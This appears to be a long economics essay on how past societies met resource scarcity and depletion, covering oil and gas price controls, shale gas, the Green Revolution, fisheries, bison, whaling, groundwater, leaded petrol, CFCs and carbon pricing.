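### How much there was to overcome

Nordhaus also estimated how much resource limits would slow growth between 1980 and 2050. He compared the expected path of the world economy with an imaginary one in which every resource stayed available without limit at its present price. The difference is the growth drag:

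| Source of drag | Loss of world output in 2050 | Slower growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| Total | 19.4% | 0.309 |

Income per head would then grow by about 1.29% a year instead of 1.6%. After seventy years, people would be about 2.5 times as rich as at the start instead of 3 times, which is a large loss but far from a collapse.

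Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative, and they leave out tropical deforestation and the loss of genetic diversity. The economist Martin Weitzman, commenting on the paper, said that spending on clean-up could understate the burden of pollution by a factor of two or three. Tripling the figure for local pollution would raise the total drag to only about 0.4 points.

Technical progress at its historical rate could have outpaced a drag of this size even if none of it had been a response to scarcity. This is good evidence for the first rival explanation, general scientific progress. But the energy estimate, half of the total, comes from a model in which prices rise as cheap fuel runs out. It measures the drag that remains when prices are free to move, and the drag could be much larger if they were not.

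### Holding the price down

The United States controlled the price of domestic oil from August 1971, when President Nixon froze wages and prices, until January 1981. Levy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reported in 1981 that uncontrolled domestic oil had sold for $22.93 a barrel in 1979. Under the controls, producers received $5.95 for most oil from older properties, and $13.20 for oil from new properties and for any output above a property's 1975 level.

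Officials hoped that the higher price for additional oil would keep companies drilling. This incentive worked badly where costs had risen, because the owner had to produce up to the 1975 level at a loss before earning the higher price. Some owners had a reason to cut output to ten barrels a day, because the government exempted properties that small from the controls starting in late 1976. Levy suggested that owners who expected the controls to end may also have left oil in the ground to sell later, as Hotelling's theory would predict.

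In the most cautious of Levy's three estimates, uncontrolled prices would eventually have raised American oil output by about 10% at 1976 prices and 29% at 1979 prices. The second figure is less reliable because it assumes a full long-run response to a price gap that had only just opened. Geology also limited how much higher prices could raise output. Even under the controls, the average price tripled between 1973 and 1979, and companies nearly doubled the number of oil wells they drilled. Yet yearly additions to reserves fell from 2.7 billion barrels in the late 1960s to 1.3 billion in 1975–78.

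The controls also encouraged people to use more oil. *Twenty Years after the Energy Crisis* (*Resources*, 1994), by the economists Douglas Bohi and Joel Darmstadter, explains that refiners with cheap domestic oil had to subsidise refiners who depended on imports. The government had restricted oil imports until 1973, but within about a year it was in effect subsidising an increase in them.

Still, consumers responded to higher prices more than the government expected, which is the main reason its ten-year projections from 1975 overstated energy use by about 25%. The same projections overstated domestic oil supply by 35%. The fuel economy standards that Congress set for cars also saved energy, and Bohi and Darmstadter note that economists still disagreed about how much the standards and higher prices had each contributed.

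Natural gas is the clearest case, because federal ceilings had kept its price in interstate trade too low since the 1960s. *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013) reports that reserves fell from 22 years of production in 1959 to less than 10 in 1979. Suppliers fell short of interstate demand by 12% in 1973 and by more than 40% in 1978. The country still had plenty of gas underground, but the low price gave producers little reason to look for it and buyers little reason to save it.

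### Shale gas

The gas shortage led to a correction through politics rather than prices. In 1978 Congress began to phase out the price ceilings, and by the early 1980s gas from certain shales and other costly sources sold for more than twice the regulated price. Congress also created a tax credit for shale gas. The credit reached 94 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1992, when gas typically sold for $1.50 to $2.50. Federal spending on fossil energy research rose from $143 million in 1974 to $1.41 billion in 1979.

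Officials paid for research because they thought private companies would do too little of it. Drilling methods are hard to patent or keep secret, and most gas producers were too small to take the risk. Some of the work was valuable, including a way to map fractures in rock from the tiny earthquakes they cause. But two other essential techniques, horizontal drilling and three-dimensional seismic imaging, came mostly from companies looking for oil.

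The boom began with a private company, Mitchell Energy, in the Barnett shale of Texas. Government research had not targeted that field, and the tax credits had little effect on Mitchell. The company could not patent its methods, so it profited by leasing land and mineral rights cheaply, learning how to produce the gas, and later selling itself to Devon Energy for far more than it had paid. It could do this because American landowners can own the minerals under their land and lease them out.

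Gas prices then rose in the 2000s as conventional production declined, and shale's share of American gas output went from 1.6% in 2000 to 23.1% in 2010. Wang and Krupnick consider technology the most important cause, but they do not try to estimate how much each cause contributed, since nobody can observe the same history with one cause removed. High prices alone were not sufficient, because shale gas already sold at a premium in the early 1980s and the boom came twenty years later, once the techniques were ready.

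### The Green Revolution

Crop prices had even less to do with the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat, rice and other crops through poor countries from the 1960s. Jacks estimates that the trend price of wheat was somewhat lower in 1950 than in 1900, so long-run prices gave little reason to start a large research effort. Hunger raises food prices only as far as hungry people can pay, and many of those at risk had very little money.

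The work began in Mexico, where disease was destroying half the wheat harvest. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Green Revolution*, the Rockefeller Foundation spent $20,000 on a survey of Mexican farming in 1943 and $192,800 on a laboratory the next year. In 1960 it joined the Ford Foundation to set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, only huge shipments of American grain had prevented famine in Asia after the war.

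*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) attributes the timing to a mixture of humanitarian concern and Cold War strategy. Western governments feared that hungry farmers would support revolutions. Colonial research had given food crops a low priority and concentrated on crops such as sugar, which supplied industry or consumers in the colonising countries. Around 1960 India's national rice programme made at most a few dozen crosses between varieties each year, while the new institute's breeders soon averaged more than 2,500.

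A seed company would have struggled to earn back this investment, because farmers can save part of a harvest and plant it again. The institutes gave their varieties away, and farmers sold or passed the seed to one another. Markets therefore helped spread the new varieties but did little to produce them. Luck also helped. Within weeks of starting, the rice breeders made the cross that led to their first great success.

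Gollin and colleagues measured the effect of new crop varieties by comparing crops that received them early with crops that received them late or not at all. They found that the new varieties raised food crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They also used differences in what each country grew to calculate that a ten-year delay would have lowered income per head in 2010 by 17%. The income estimate is less certain than the yield estimate because countries that grew a lot of rice and wheat may have become richer for other reasons too, and the comparison may not remove all of them.

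The same study estimates that a ten-year delay would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, because higher yields led to lower birth rates. Better harvests thus caused some of the slowdown in population growth, so the slowdown is hard to count as a separate explanation.

Forecasts of hunger may have been wrong partly because people acted on them. William Vogt and Henry Fairfield Osborn both published bestselling warnings in 1948, before most of the crop-breeding research began. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, too late to have prompted that research. The breeders did not think they had refuted the pessimists. Norman Borlaug, who led the wheat work, called the Green Revolution a temporary reprieve when he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 (Kovarik 2026, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*).

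### Gains that may not repeat

*Long-run availability of mineral commodities* (Humphreys, 2013) argues that three forces that held down mineral prices may be weakening. The first is economies of scale. Mines that process at least 10 million tons of ore a year produced 20% of the world's copper in 1970 and 80% in 2000. The largest mining trucks carried 27 tonnes in the 1960s and 310 tonnes by the late 1990s. Another proportional increase of that size would require a truck that could carry about 3,500 tonnes, and newly discovered ore bodies are not getting bigger.

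The second is cheap energy. Energy accounts for 15 to 30% of the operating cost of producing metals. The real price of oil fell for about a century before the 1970s, and Humphreys doubted it would do so again. The third is the opening of rich new mining regions, such as the Pilbara in Western Australia in the 1960s and Chile, Peru and Indonesia in the 1980s and 1990s. Explorers found nothing comparable during the boom of the 2000s, despite spending far more. A new copper mine used to cost about $5,000 for each tonne of yearly capacity, and the latest large ones cost $10,000 to $20,000.

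Humphreys admits that some of this may be temporary, because builders and equipment makers charge more during a boom. Optimists can also point to *Findings and Implications*, another chapter of Tilton's 2001 study, which credits new technology with holding off the effects of depletion for 130 years while population and mineral use soared. But Tilton wrote that people who are sure this will or won't continue ask others "to share their faith, or lack of faith, in technology".

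Industries' record of adapting to scarcity is strong evidence that they can solve problems nobody has yet described. It is weaker evidence about future prices if some of the gains can happen only once, as when a country with rich deposits first lets in foreign mining companies. Prices since 2013 have not settled the argument, since the boom that Humphreys observed had largely faded by 2023 but several metals have since reached record prices.

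### Which part was automatic

The responses that paid for themselves quickly were the most automatic. Toolmakers used less cobalt and oil companies drilled more wells because they could see a gain within a few years, and neither needed a forecast or a plan for the whole economy. Even these responses depended on law and policy. Mitchell needed mineral rights it could lease and sell, and gas companies in the 1970s needed permission to charge what gas was worth.

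Much of the century-long fall in resource costs came from companies trying to cut costs and from general technical progress. Most of the resulting improvements, such as better machines and bigger mines, would probably have come without any shortage. Because they weren't a response to danger, we can't expect a new danger such as misaligned AI to produce similar ones.

The Green Revolution was the least automatic of these responses to scarcity. A few foundations and governments chose to fund research that seed companies had little reason to do, and they could have decided against it or started ten years later. Shale gas needed both public research and commercial effort, so it doesn't show that either is enough alone.

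## Fisheries, wildlife and groundwater: where rising prices sped up depletion

For most of history, most wild fish have been under open access, meaning that anyone may take them and no one can reserve them for later. A skipper who leaves a cod in the sea therefore usually leaves it for another boat. Mitchell Energy, by contrast, could leave shale gas in the ground for a year and expect to find it there, because nobody else had the right to drill on its leases. A higher price still rewards people for supplying more fish, but the quickest way to do that is to catch the ones that remain.

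### Gordon's fishery

Gordon (1954) set out the standard theory in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, where he blamed overfishing on the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". In 1951 the Canadian government had employed him to study the fisheries of Prince Edward Island. According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024), landings there had not risen for years although there were many more traps and fishermen.

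The owner of a fishing ground would charge boats to use it, as a landlord charges a farmer. If nobody owns it, anyone thinking of buying a boat compares only what the boat would earn with what it would cost. Each new boat leaves fewer fish for the others, but its buyer doesn't pay for that. People keep adding boats until revenue equals cost and nobody makes more than they could in another job.

Gordon's own equations had no price for fish, and in them an extra boat always added something to the total catch. The biologist Milner Schaefer supplied the missing biology three years later. In his version a fish stock grows each year by

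growth = g × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the stock, K is the largest stock the sea can support, and g is the growth rate when fish are few. If each boat catches a share q of the stock and costs c a year, and fish sell at a price p, boats stop joining when p × q × S = c. The stock then settles at

S = c / (p × q)

so doubling the price halves the stock. Suppose the sea can support 100,000 tonnes, g is 0.4, each boat catches a thousandth of the stock every year, and a boat costs $40,000 a year to run:

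| Price per tonne | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 80,000 | 6,400 | 80 |
| $800 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| $1,000 | 40,000 | 9,600 | 240 |
| $2,000 | 20,000 | 6,400 | 320 |
| $4,000 | 10,000 | 3,600 | 360 |

At first a higher price increases the catch, as it would increase copper production. Above $800, further increases reduce the catch because the boats have cut the stock so far that it produces less each year. The catch is the same at $2,000 as at $500, but it takes four times as many boats.

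In *The Backward-Bending Supply Curve of the Fishing Industry* (1970), Copes pointed out that in such a fishery the same demand may be consistent with a large catch at a low price or a small catch at a high one. A temporary boom can push the fishery from the large catch to the small one, and it may stay there after the boom ends, partly because boats take longer to wear out than to build. *Supply and demand drive a critical transition to dysfunctional fisheries* extends the argument to lasting growth in population and incomes, which could tip one fishery after another into the low-catch state.

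A single owner facing a price of $2,000 a tonne would run 160 boats instead of 320. The stock would be 60,000 tonnes, the catch would rise to 9,600 tonnes, and the owner would make a profit of $12.8 million a year, compared with none for anyone under open access. No skipper can achieve this alone, because one who leaves a tonne of fish to breed will share the offspring with 319 other boats.

Ownership doesn't always prevent depletion either. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that the owner of a slow-breeding animal may make the most money by killing the whole stock and investing the proceeds. If whales increase by 4% a year and a bank pays 8%, an owner who cares only about profit has little reason to keep them alive.

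Open access does not have to end in extinction. As fish become harder to find, each boat catches less and some stop fishing, so 10,000 tonnes remain in the sea even at a price of $4,000. But this protects the stock only if catches per boat fall along with it.

### Newfoundland cod

The brake on depletion largely failed for the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the peak catch at 810,000 tonnes, in 1968, when foreign trawlers could fish most of the banks freely. Catches then fell through the 1970s. Canada extended its fishing limit to 200 miles in 1977 and set quotas for the stock. The stock briefly recovered, and fleets landed around 250,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s. It collapsed in the early 1990s, and the government stopped most cod fishing in 1992, which put some 30,000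 people out of work.

Cod gather in dense shoals, and fishing crews go where the shoals are. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, a review of the collapse, reports that the share of research survey tows that caught very little rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992, while the share with a middling catch fell from 22% to 2%. But throughout that period, about 1.5% of tows still hit a dense shoal. A trawler crew that knew how to find those shoals could go on filling its nets as cod disappeared elsewhere. In the formula above, q rose as S fell, so a tonne of cod cost little more to catch, and there was little warning of the collapse in either costs or prices.

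Officials had quotas by then, so the final collapse was a failure of regulation as well as of open access. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, explain that optimistic forecasts encouraged people to build too many boats and that optimistic stock estimates led to quotas that were too high. Many people also plausibly blame scientists for trusting the fleet's catch rates, but *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* cautions that researchers have not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data.

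The water was also unusually cold at the time, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) report that careful analysts found overfishing alone the best explanation, though cold water may have contributed by crowding the cod together. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* gives the environment a larger role, arguing that climate, capelin and decades of fishing together moved the cod south, where fleets could reach them more easily. The official assessment also attributes the wider collapse of the region's marine life to both cold and overfishing. The cold does not justify the quotas, because poor conditions for cod were a reason to catch fewer of them.

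Commercial fishing for northern cod reopened in 2024, after a 32-year moratorium. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes in 2026, less than fleets caught in 1968 alone. It gives a 70% chance that the stock is in its "healthy zone". ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* reports that no other cod stock in the world now has more spawning fish.

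Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* objects that the label changed mainly because scientists lowered the benchmarks. The department admits that the revised benchmarks have made the stock look better than the quantity of fish alone would justify. But the department's estimates for 2024 and 2026 come from the same model and show a 60% rise, so Oceana goes too far in denying any meaningful increase.

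The government has set a commercial quota of 59,000 tonnes for 2026–27, according to Oceans North (2026), a conservation group that opposed the increase. The department's scientists estimate a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now if people take about 64,000 tonnes a year in total, compared with a 21% chance if there is no fishing.

### Bison and the world price of leather

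Around 1865 there were 10 to 15 million bison on the Great Plains. By the late 1880s fewer than 100 remained wild in the Plains states. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, traces most of the killing to the invention, around 1870, of a cheap way to make bison hide into leather. Most hides had been worthless until then, but once tanners in England and Germany had the method, hunters could get almost $3 a hide. A crew of four could kill 60 animals a day and take in $4,500 a month, when four men might have earned $200 between them in other work.

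The price hardly moved after that. Hunters received $2.94 a hide in 1873, $2.12 in 1878 and $2.34 in 1885, when the herds were gone, according to Taylor's reconstruction. Tanners could use cattle hide for the same boot soles and machine belts, and bison made up at most 3 or 4% of the roughly 33 million hides the world exported each year, so leather buyers never faced a shortage. If hunters could have sold only in America, the glut of the early 1870s would have pushed down the price and slowed the killing. Later, a rising price might have alerted the government, although it could also have drawn hunters back for the last animals.

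Few records of the kill survive. Taylor subtracted an estimate for cattle from American hide exports and arrived at about six million bison hides between 1871 and 1883, which implies almost nine million dead animals. European import figures for the 1870s roughly agree. Taylor calls the case largely circumstantial, but it explains the timing better than the railways do, because the Union Pacific had crossed bison country several years before the slaughter began.

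Nine million hides in thirteen years is about 690,000 a year. Taylor calculates that a herd of 7.5 million could have supplied 750,000 a year indefinitely. Hunters might therefore have exported about as many hides over the same period and still had large herds at the end, but no hunter had a reason to kill fewer animals. The comparison leaves out animals killed for meat and robes.

In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect female bison from everyone except Native hunters, but President Grant didn't sign it and it never became law. Columbus Delano, the Interior Secretary, had written that he would not seriously regret the disappearance of the bison, because it would make Native peoples depend on farming. Policing the plains would have been very hard, but nearly all the hides left through a few ports, and Taylor thinks an export tax there could have worked.

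*Buffaloed* (2011), a pro-market post on the blog Cafe Hayek, accepts much of this history but presents it as capitalist institutions working. That is hard to believe given the waste. Richard Dodge, an army officer who watched the hunt, estimated that in 1871 hunters killed five bison for every hide that reached a train. The post's argument about ownership is stronger, since a few ranchers caught and bred bison as the animals became rare, and their private herds probably saved the species.

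### Lamp oil and whales

Kerosene replaced whale oil in most lamps within a few decades of the first Pennsylvania oil well in 1859. This substitution solved the scarcity of lamp oil very well. Households got cheaper light, and the American whaling fleet shrank.

Whalers found other products to sell. Corset makers wanted baleen, the flexible plates through which some whales filter their food, and its price rose to about $5 a pound around 1900 as bowhead whales became rare. At that price, crews sailed into the Arctic for baleen alone and often abandoned the rest of the animal. Then chemists learned to harden whale oil into a fat suitable for margarine and soap. By then, steam-powered boats with explosive harpoons could catch the fast species that had escaped sailing ships, and factory ships processed them at sea.

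Whalers killed almost three million whales in the twentieth century. These included more than 700,000 sperm whales, compared with roughly 300,000 in the previous two centuries combined, when sperm oil lit lamps. Blue whales in the Antarctic fell from around 240,000 to a few hundred. The whaling nations agreed on quotas after the Second World War, but they set them too high and at first let all fleets compete for shares of a single total. Soviet crews killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported.

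Kerosene replaced whale oil as a lamp fuel, but whales remained unprotected. Any new use for them could revive the hunt, and better ships made the hunting more destructive. Substitutes did eventually help. By 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, vegetable oils had taken over the margarine and soap markets, so most countries had little left to lose by agreeing.

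### Water that costs only the pumping

Groundwater depletion is slower. A farmer on the American High Plains can keep strangers off the land, but the water beneath it flows towards whichever well pumps hardest. Farmers generally pay for the well and the energy to pump, but not for the water.

Suppose a farmer lifts water 60 metres with a pump that is 60% efficient and pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each cubic metre costs about 2.7 cents to pump. If the water table drops by 5 metres, the cost rises by only about 0.2 cents. If a hundred similar farmers share the aquifer, each bears a hundredth of the extra cost that their own pumping causes. A good price for maize can easily outweigh that increase. In Punjab, India, the state gives farmers free electricity, so they don't pay even the basic cost of pumping.

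The US Geological Survey estimates that by 2019 the High Plains aquifer, most of which is the Ogallala formation, had lost about 286 million acre-feet (350 cubic kilometres) of water since large-scale irrigation began around 1950. That is roughly 9% of what farmers could have recovered. The water table had fallen by 5 metres on average, but by more than 12 metres in Texas and hardly at all in Nebraska. Although the total loss is modest, wells in some places can no longer supply a field.

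*Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* (Jasechko, Perrone and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,693 aquifer systems worldwide. Water levels were falling by more than 10 centimetres a year in 36% of them and by more than half a metre a year in 12%. In 30% the decline had sped up over the past four decades.

Some economists doubt that shared access is to blame for much of this. Micha Gisser and David Sánchez calculated in 1980 that perfect management of a large aquifer in New Mexico would have made farmers hardly better off than unrestricted pumping. When an aquifer is very large, one farmer's pumping barely affects the others, and even a single owner would want to use most of the water eventually. The result suggests that depletion is not always wasteful, but it assumes that the water level is the same across the whole aquifer and leaves out rivers that dry up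 when the water table drops.

More efficient irrigation equipment did not save as much groundwater as its supporters hoped. Kansas subsidised more efficient sprinklers, but Lisa Pfeiffer and Cynthia Lin found in 2014 that farmers who installed them pumped more water, partly because they irrigated more land and grew crops that need more water. Jevons had described the same pattern in Scottish ironworks, where greater efficiency raised total coal use.

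### Rules for sharing

Garrett Hardin, the ecologist who made "the tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, wanted state coercion. Karpoff (2021) thinks Hardin mistakenly blamed human freedom in a crowded world, whereas Gordon and later economists had blamed missing property rights. But property does not have to be private. Bishop complained that economists had confused common property, which a group owns and regulates, with resources that nobody controls. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed the evidence and found that private, state and communal ownership could all work.

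The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many examples of communities that managed a shared resource for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that in arrangements that lasted, it was usually clear who could use the resource, users helped write the rules, someone monitored the users, and penalties started small. These conditions are much easier to meet in a village than on the high seas. Most of her cases are arrangements that survived, so they are better evidence that shared management can work than of how often it does.

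Limits and charges have worked for groundwater. In the 1940s, after a lawsuit, the cities and companies that pumped from the Raymond Basin near Los Angeles agreed to cut their use by about a third. In 2012 farmers in one part of north-western Kansas adopted a plan to pump 20% less over five years, and later studies found they cut by more than that. Water levels under Bangkok rose after the government licensed wells and charged for the water itself.

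Fisheries economists have mostly recommended catch shares. The government limits the total catch and gives each holder a percentage of it, which in many schemes they can sell. In the example above, a limit of 9,600 tonnes and a price of $2,000 could leave a profit of $12.8 million a year, so a 1% share would earn $128,000. Its holder would gain if the stock grew, and would no longer need to race other boats to the fish. Before Alaska's halibut fishery adopted shares in 1995, boats in some areas caught the whole year's quota in two or three days. Afterwards the season lasted about eight months.

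The best-known test is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* by Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008). It covered more than 11,000 fisheries, 121 of them with catch shares, from 1950 to 2003, and counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below a tenth of its record catch. By 2003, about 14% of the fisheries with catch shares had collapsed, half the rate of the others. A gap remained when the authors compared similar fisheries.

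Catch is a poor measure of fish in the sea, though, because closing a fishery to protect it also cuts the catch and so registers as a "collapse". Countries that adopt catch shares may also have better scientists and stricter enforcement. Timothy Essington found in 2010 that North American catch shares made catches and stocks steadier but did not clearly make the stocks larger. Pacific halibut declined for years under them. The shares ended the race to fish, but they could not keep young halibut alive or determine the right catch limit. Officials can set that limit too high, as Canada did for cod.

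Other critics object to privatisation. Choices' *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy* argues that Gordon blamed common property for a problem it does not cause, and that his successors insisted on privatising fisheries as the only cure. It also points out that most fish, unlike fields, move around. The objection has merit because much of the benefit attributed to private shares may come from the limit on the total catch, which a government could impose while renting out the right to fish. Most schemes instead gave the shares free to whoever was already fishing, and those people could sell them for large sums while crews and small ports lost their work.

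### Which losses were reversible

Living stocks can recover if people stop overharvesting them in time. North America again has several hundred thousand bison, though most are livestock. The humpback whales that breed off Brazil have recovered from a few hundred to about 25,000, probably close to their original number. Antarctic blue whales are also increasing, but after more than half a century of protection they number only in the thousands, a small fraction of their original population. Northern cod took three decades to support a modest fishery again.

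Much of the southern Ogallala aquifer would take thousands of years to refill. Pumping can also destroy the space that held the water. In California's San Joaquin Valley, the ground sank by more than 8 metres in one place between the 1920s and the 1970s as layers of clay permanently collapsed.

The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, is the clearest case of a price that kept rising until the species died out. Hunters had killed most of the birds for feathers, meat and oil. As the auk became rare, collectors paid more for its skins and eggs, and in 1844 Icelandic fishermen killed the last known breeding pair for a dealer.

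Even where the animals came back, the people who had depended on them did not always recover. The economists Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones found that people in Native nations that relied on bison were once among the tallest in the world, and that the generations born after the slaughter lost all of that height advantage. Income per head in these nations is still about 25% lower than in nations that never relied on bison.

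## Pollution and climate: costs that had no price

Overfishing eventually hurts fishers, because their catches shrink. But a power station can fill the air with smoke without running short of coal or anything else it needs, and the people who fall ill downwind pay their own medical bills.

### Why a firm emits too much

Suppose a power station emits 100 tons of a pollutant a day, and each ton does $40 of damage to its neighbours. The first ton costs almost nothing to remove, the twentieth costs $20 and the fortieth $40, because engineers start with the easiest repairs. The owner removes none, since even a cheap repair costs something and earns nothing. Now suppose the government charges the owner for each ton. The owner will remove every ton that costs less to remove than the charge:

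| Charge per ton | Tons removed | Cost of removal | Damage avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 | 20 | $200 | $800 | $600 |
| $40 | 40 | $800 | $1,600 | $800 |
| $80 | 80 | $3,200 | $3,200 | $0 |

The best charge equals the damage. A charge half that size still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain, but one twice that size leaves no gain. In each case, the owner needs to know only the charge, not the damage.

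Without a charge on pollution, a power station's owner pays nothing for each additional ton of smoke, however much is already in the air. If a city grows up downwind and the damage doubles to $80 a ton, the owner's costs don't change. Some prices do rise, such as those of air filters and flood insurance, but the people who pay them don't decide how much the power station emits.

A single laundry next door might pay a polluter to cut back, but a million neighbours would find that much harder to arrange because each would prefer to let the others pay. People not yet born cannot contribute at all.

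### Lead, ozone and carbon dioxide

Somebody therefore has to notice the damage and persuade governments to act. The time this took differed greatly between three pollutants:

| Pollutant | Signal | Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Scientists' warnings from 1922, then deaths among factory workers | 50 to 70 years to the American and European phase-outs | Limits, then bans |
| CFCs, which destroy ozone | A calculation in 1974, then measurements in 1985 | 13 years to a treaty | Shrinking limits on production |
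| Carbon dioxide | A calculation in 1896, then measurements from 1958 | 94 years to the first carbon tax | Prices on less than a third of greenhouse gas emissions |

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Alcohol also worked, but a penny's worth of lead could treat a gallon of fuel. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated that the company could make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005).

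Fear of scarcity also contributed to the use of lead in gasoline. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, expected oil shortages by the 1940s or 1950s. He wanted to use lead to make high-compression engines possible, so that cars could later switch to alcohol made from plants. When oil proved plentiful, the company dropped the plan to switch to alcohol but continued to use lead.

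A chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust from petrol would hang over busy streets. Midgley replied that General Motors had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Two years later, five workers at a lead additive plant in New Jersey became delirious and died within a week. The state closed the plant, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. But in 1926 the Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained it.

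Officials reacted to the workers' deaths within days but took half a century to deal with the slow poisoning of children. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted in 1925 that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be almost universal before anyone recognised the danger. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, blame the delay partly on control of the evidence. For decades, nearly all the researchers who studied the additive worked for the industry or took its money. Government researchers on one early study had to submit their drafts to the additive's manufacturer for approval. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists finally showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

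The American phase-out of leaded petrol began in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new smog laws, which gave carmakers their own reason to want unleaded petrol. The last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* reports a UN Environment Programme estimate that the global phase-out would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and save $2.44 trillion. The dollar figure includes a fall in crime, which is hard to attribute to lead, but even a hundredth of the total would far exceed the profit Midgley had hoped for.

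Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which neither catch fire nor poison people and so made refrigerators much safer. In 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would break apart high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

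DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, as a treaty became more likely. The treaty then reduced the supply of CFCs year by year, and the United States added a tax of $1.37 a pound in 1990. The shrinking supply and the tax made CFCs expensive, as depletion would make an ore expensive. Rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to cut back.

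CFCs were an easier problem than carbon dioxide. A few chemical companies made most of them and could expect to sell the substitutes too, and CFCs made up little of a refrigerator's price. Carbon dioxide comes from almost everything people burn, and coal companies are unlikely to become leading manufacturers of solar panels.

### What emitters pay for carbon

In 2010, only 7% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions carried a carbon price, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. By May 2026, 87 carbon taxes and trading systems covered just over 29% of all greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The average price was nearly $21 a ton, twice the level a decade earlier. Governments collected more than $107 billion in 2025.

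Averaged over all the world's emissions, including those outside these systems, the price is about $6 a ton. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage at $120 to $340 a ton, depending mainly on how much weight it gave to the future. A charge of $21 a ton adds about 2 cents to a kilowatt-hour from coal, which can be enough to change which power station runs. It adds only about 5 cents to a litre of petrol.

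Carbon prices also vary widely around the average. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports a price of $68 in Europe and Central Asia, where governments collect more than 85% of the revenue. In mid-2025, carbon prices covered around half of emissions from power and industry but none from farming, according to S&P Global. Direct carbon prices are only part of the incentive to cut emissions, since many countries tax petrol heavily and others subsidise it.

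Governments can repeal the carbon prices they create. Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025, which is the main reason the world's carbon tax revenue fell by 20% that year. India, Japan and Vietnam have introduced new carbon prices, so coverage is still growing. Governments can also hold down scarcity prices, as the United States did with oil in the 1970s. But the price of oil rises on its own once governments lift the controls, while a carbon price exists only as long as a government enforces it.

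### Why inventors stayed with fossil fuels

Inventors tend to work on whatever buyers spend most on, and in energy that has long been fossil fuels. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out where this leads. In their model, the economy produces everything from a clean and a dirty input. Scientists choose which one to improve, and they build on the technology that already exists for it. If research is equally productive in both fields, then

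profit from clean research / profit from dirty research ≈ (C / D)^((1 − α) × (ε − 1))

Here C and D are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, and α is the share of machines in production costs, set at one-third. If clean technology is half as productive and ε is 3, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. Scientists therefore improve the dirty technology, which makes clean research even less attractive the next year. Dirty production keeps growing until it causes an environmental disaster.

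A research subsidy can reverse this. Suppose that whichever technology the scientists work on improves by 2% a year, the rate in the paper's numerical example. If the subsidy draws all of them into clean research, clean technology catches up in 35 years. The government can then end the subsidy, because clean research has become more profitable. If the government waits ten years to start, the gap widens and the subsidy has to last 45 years, so clean technology catches up 20 years later.

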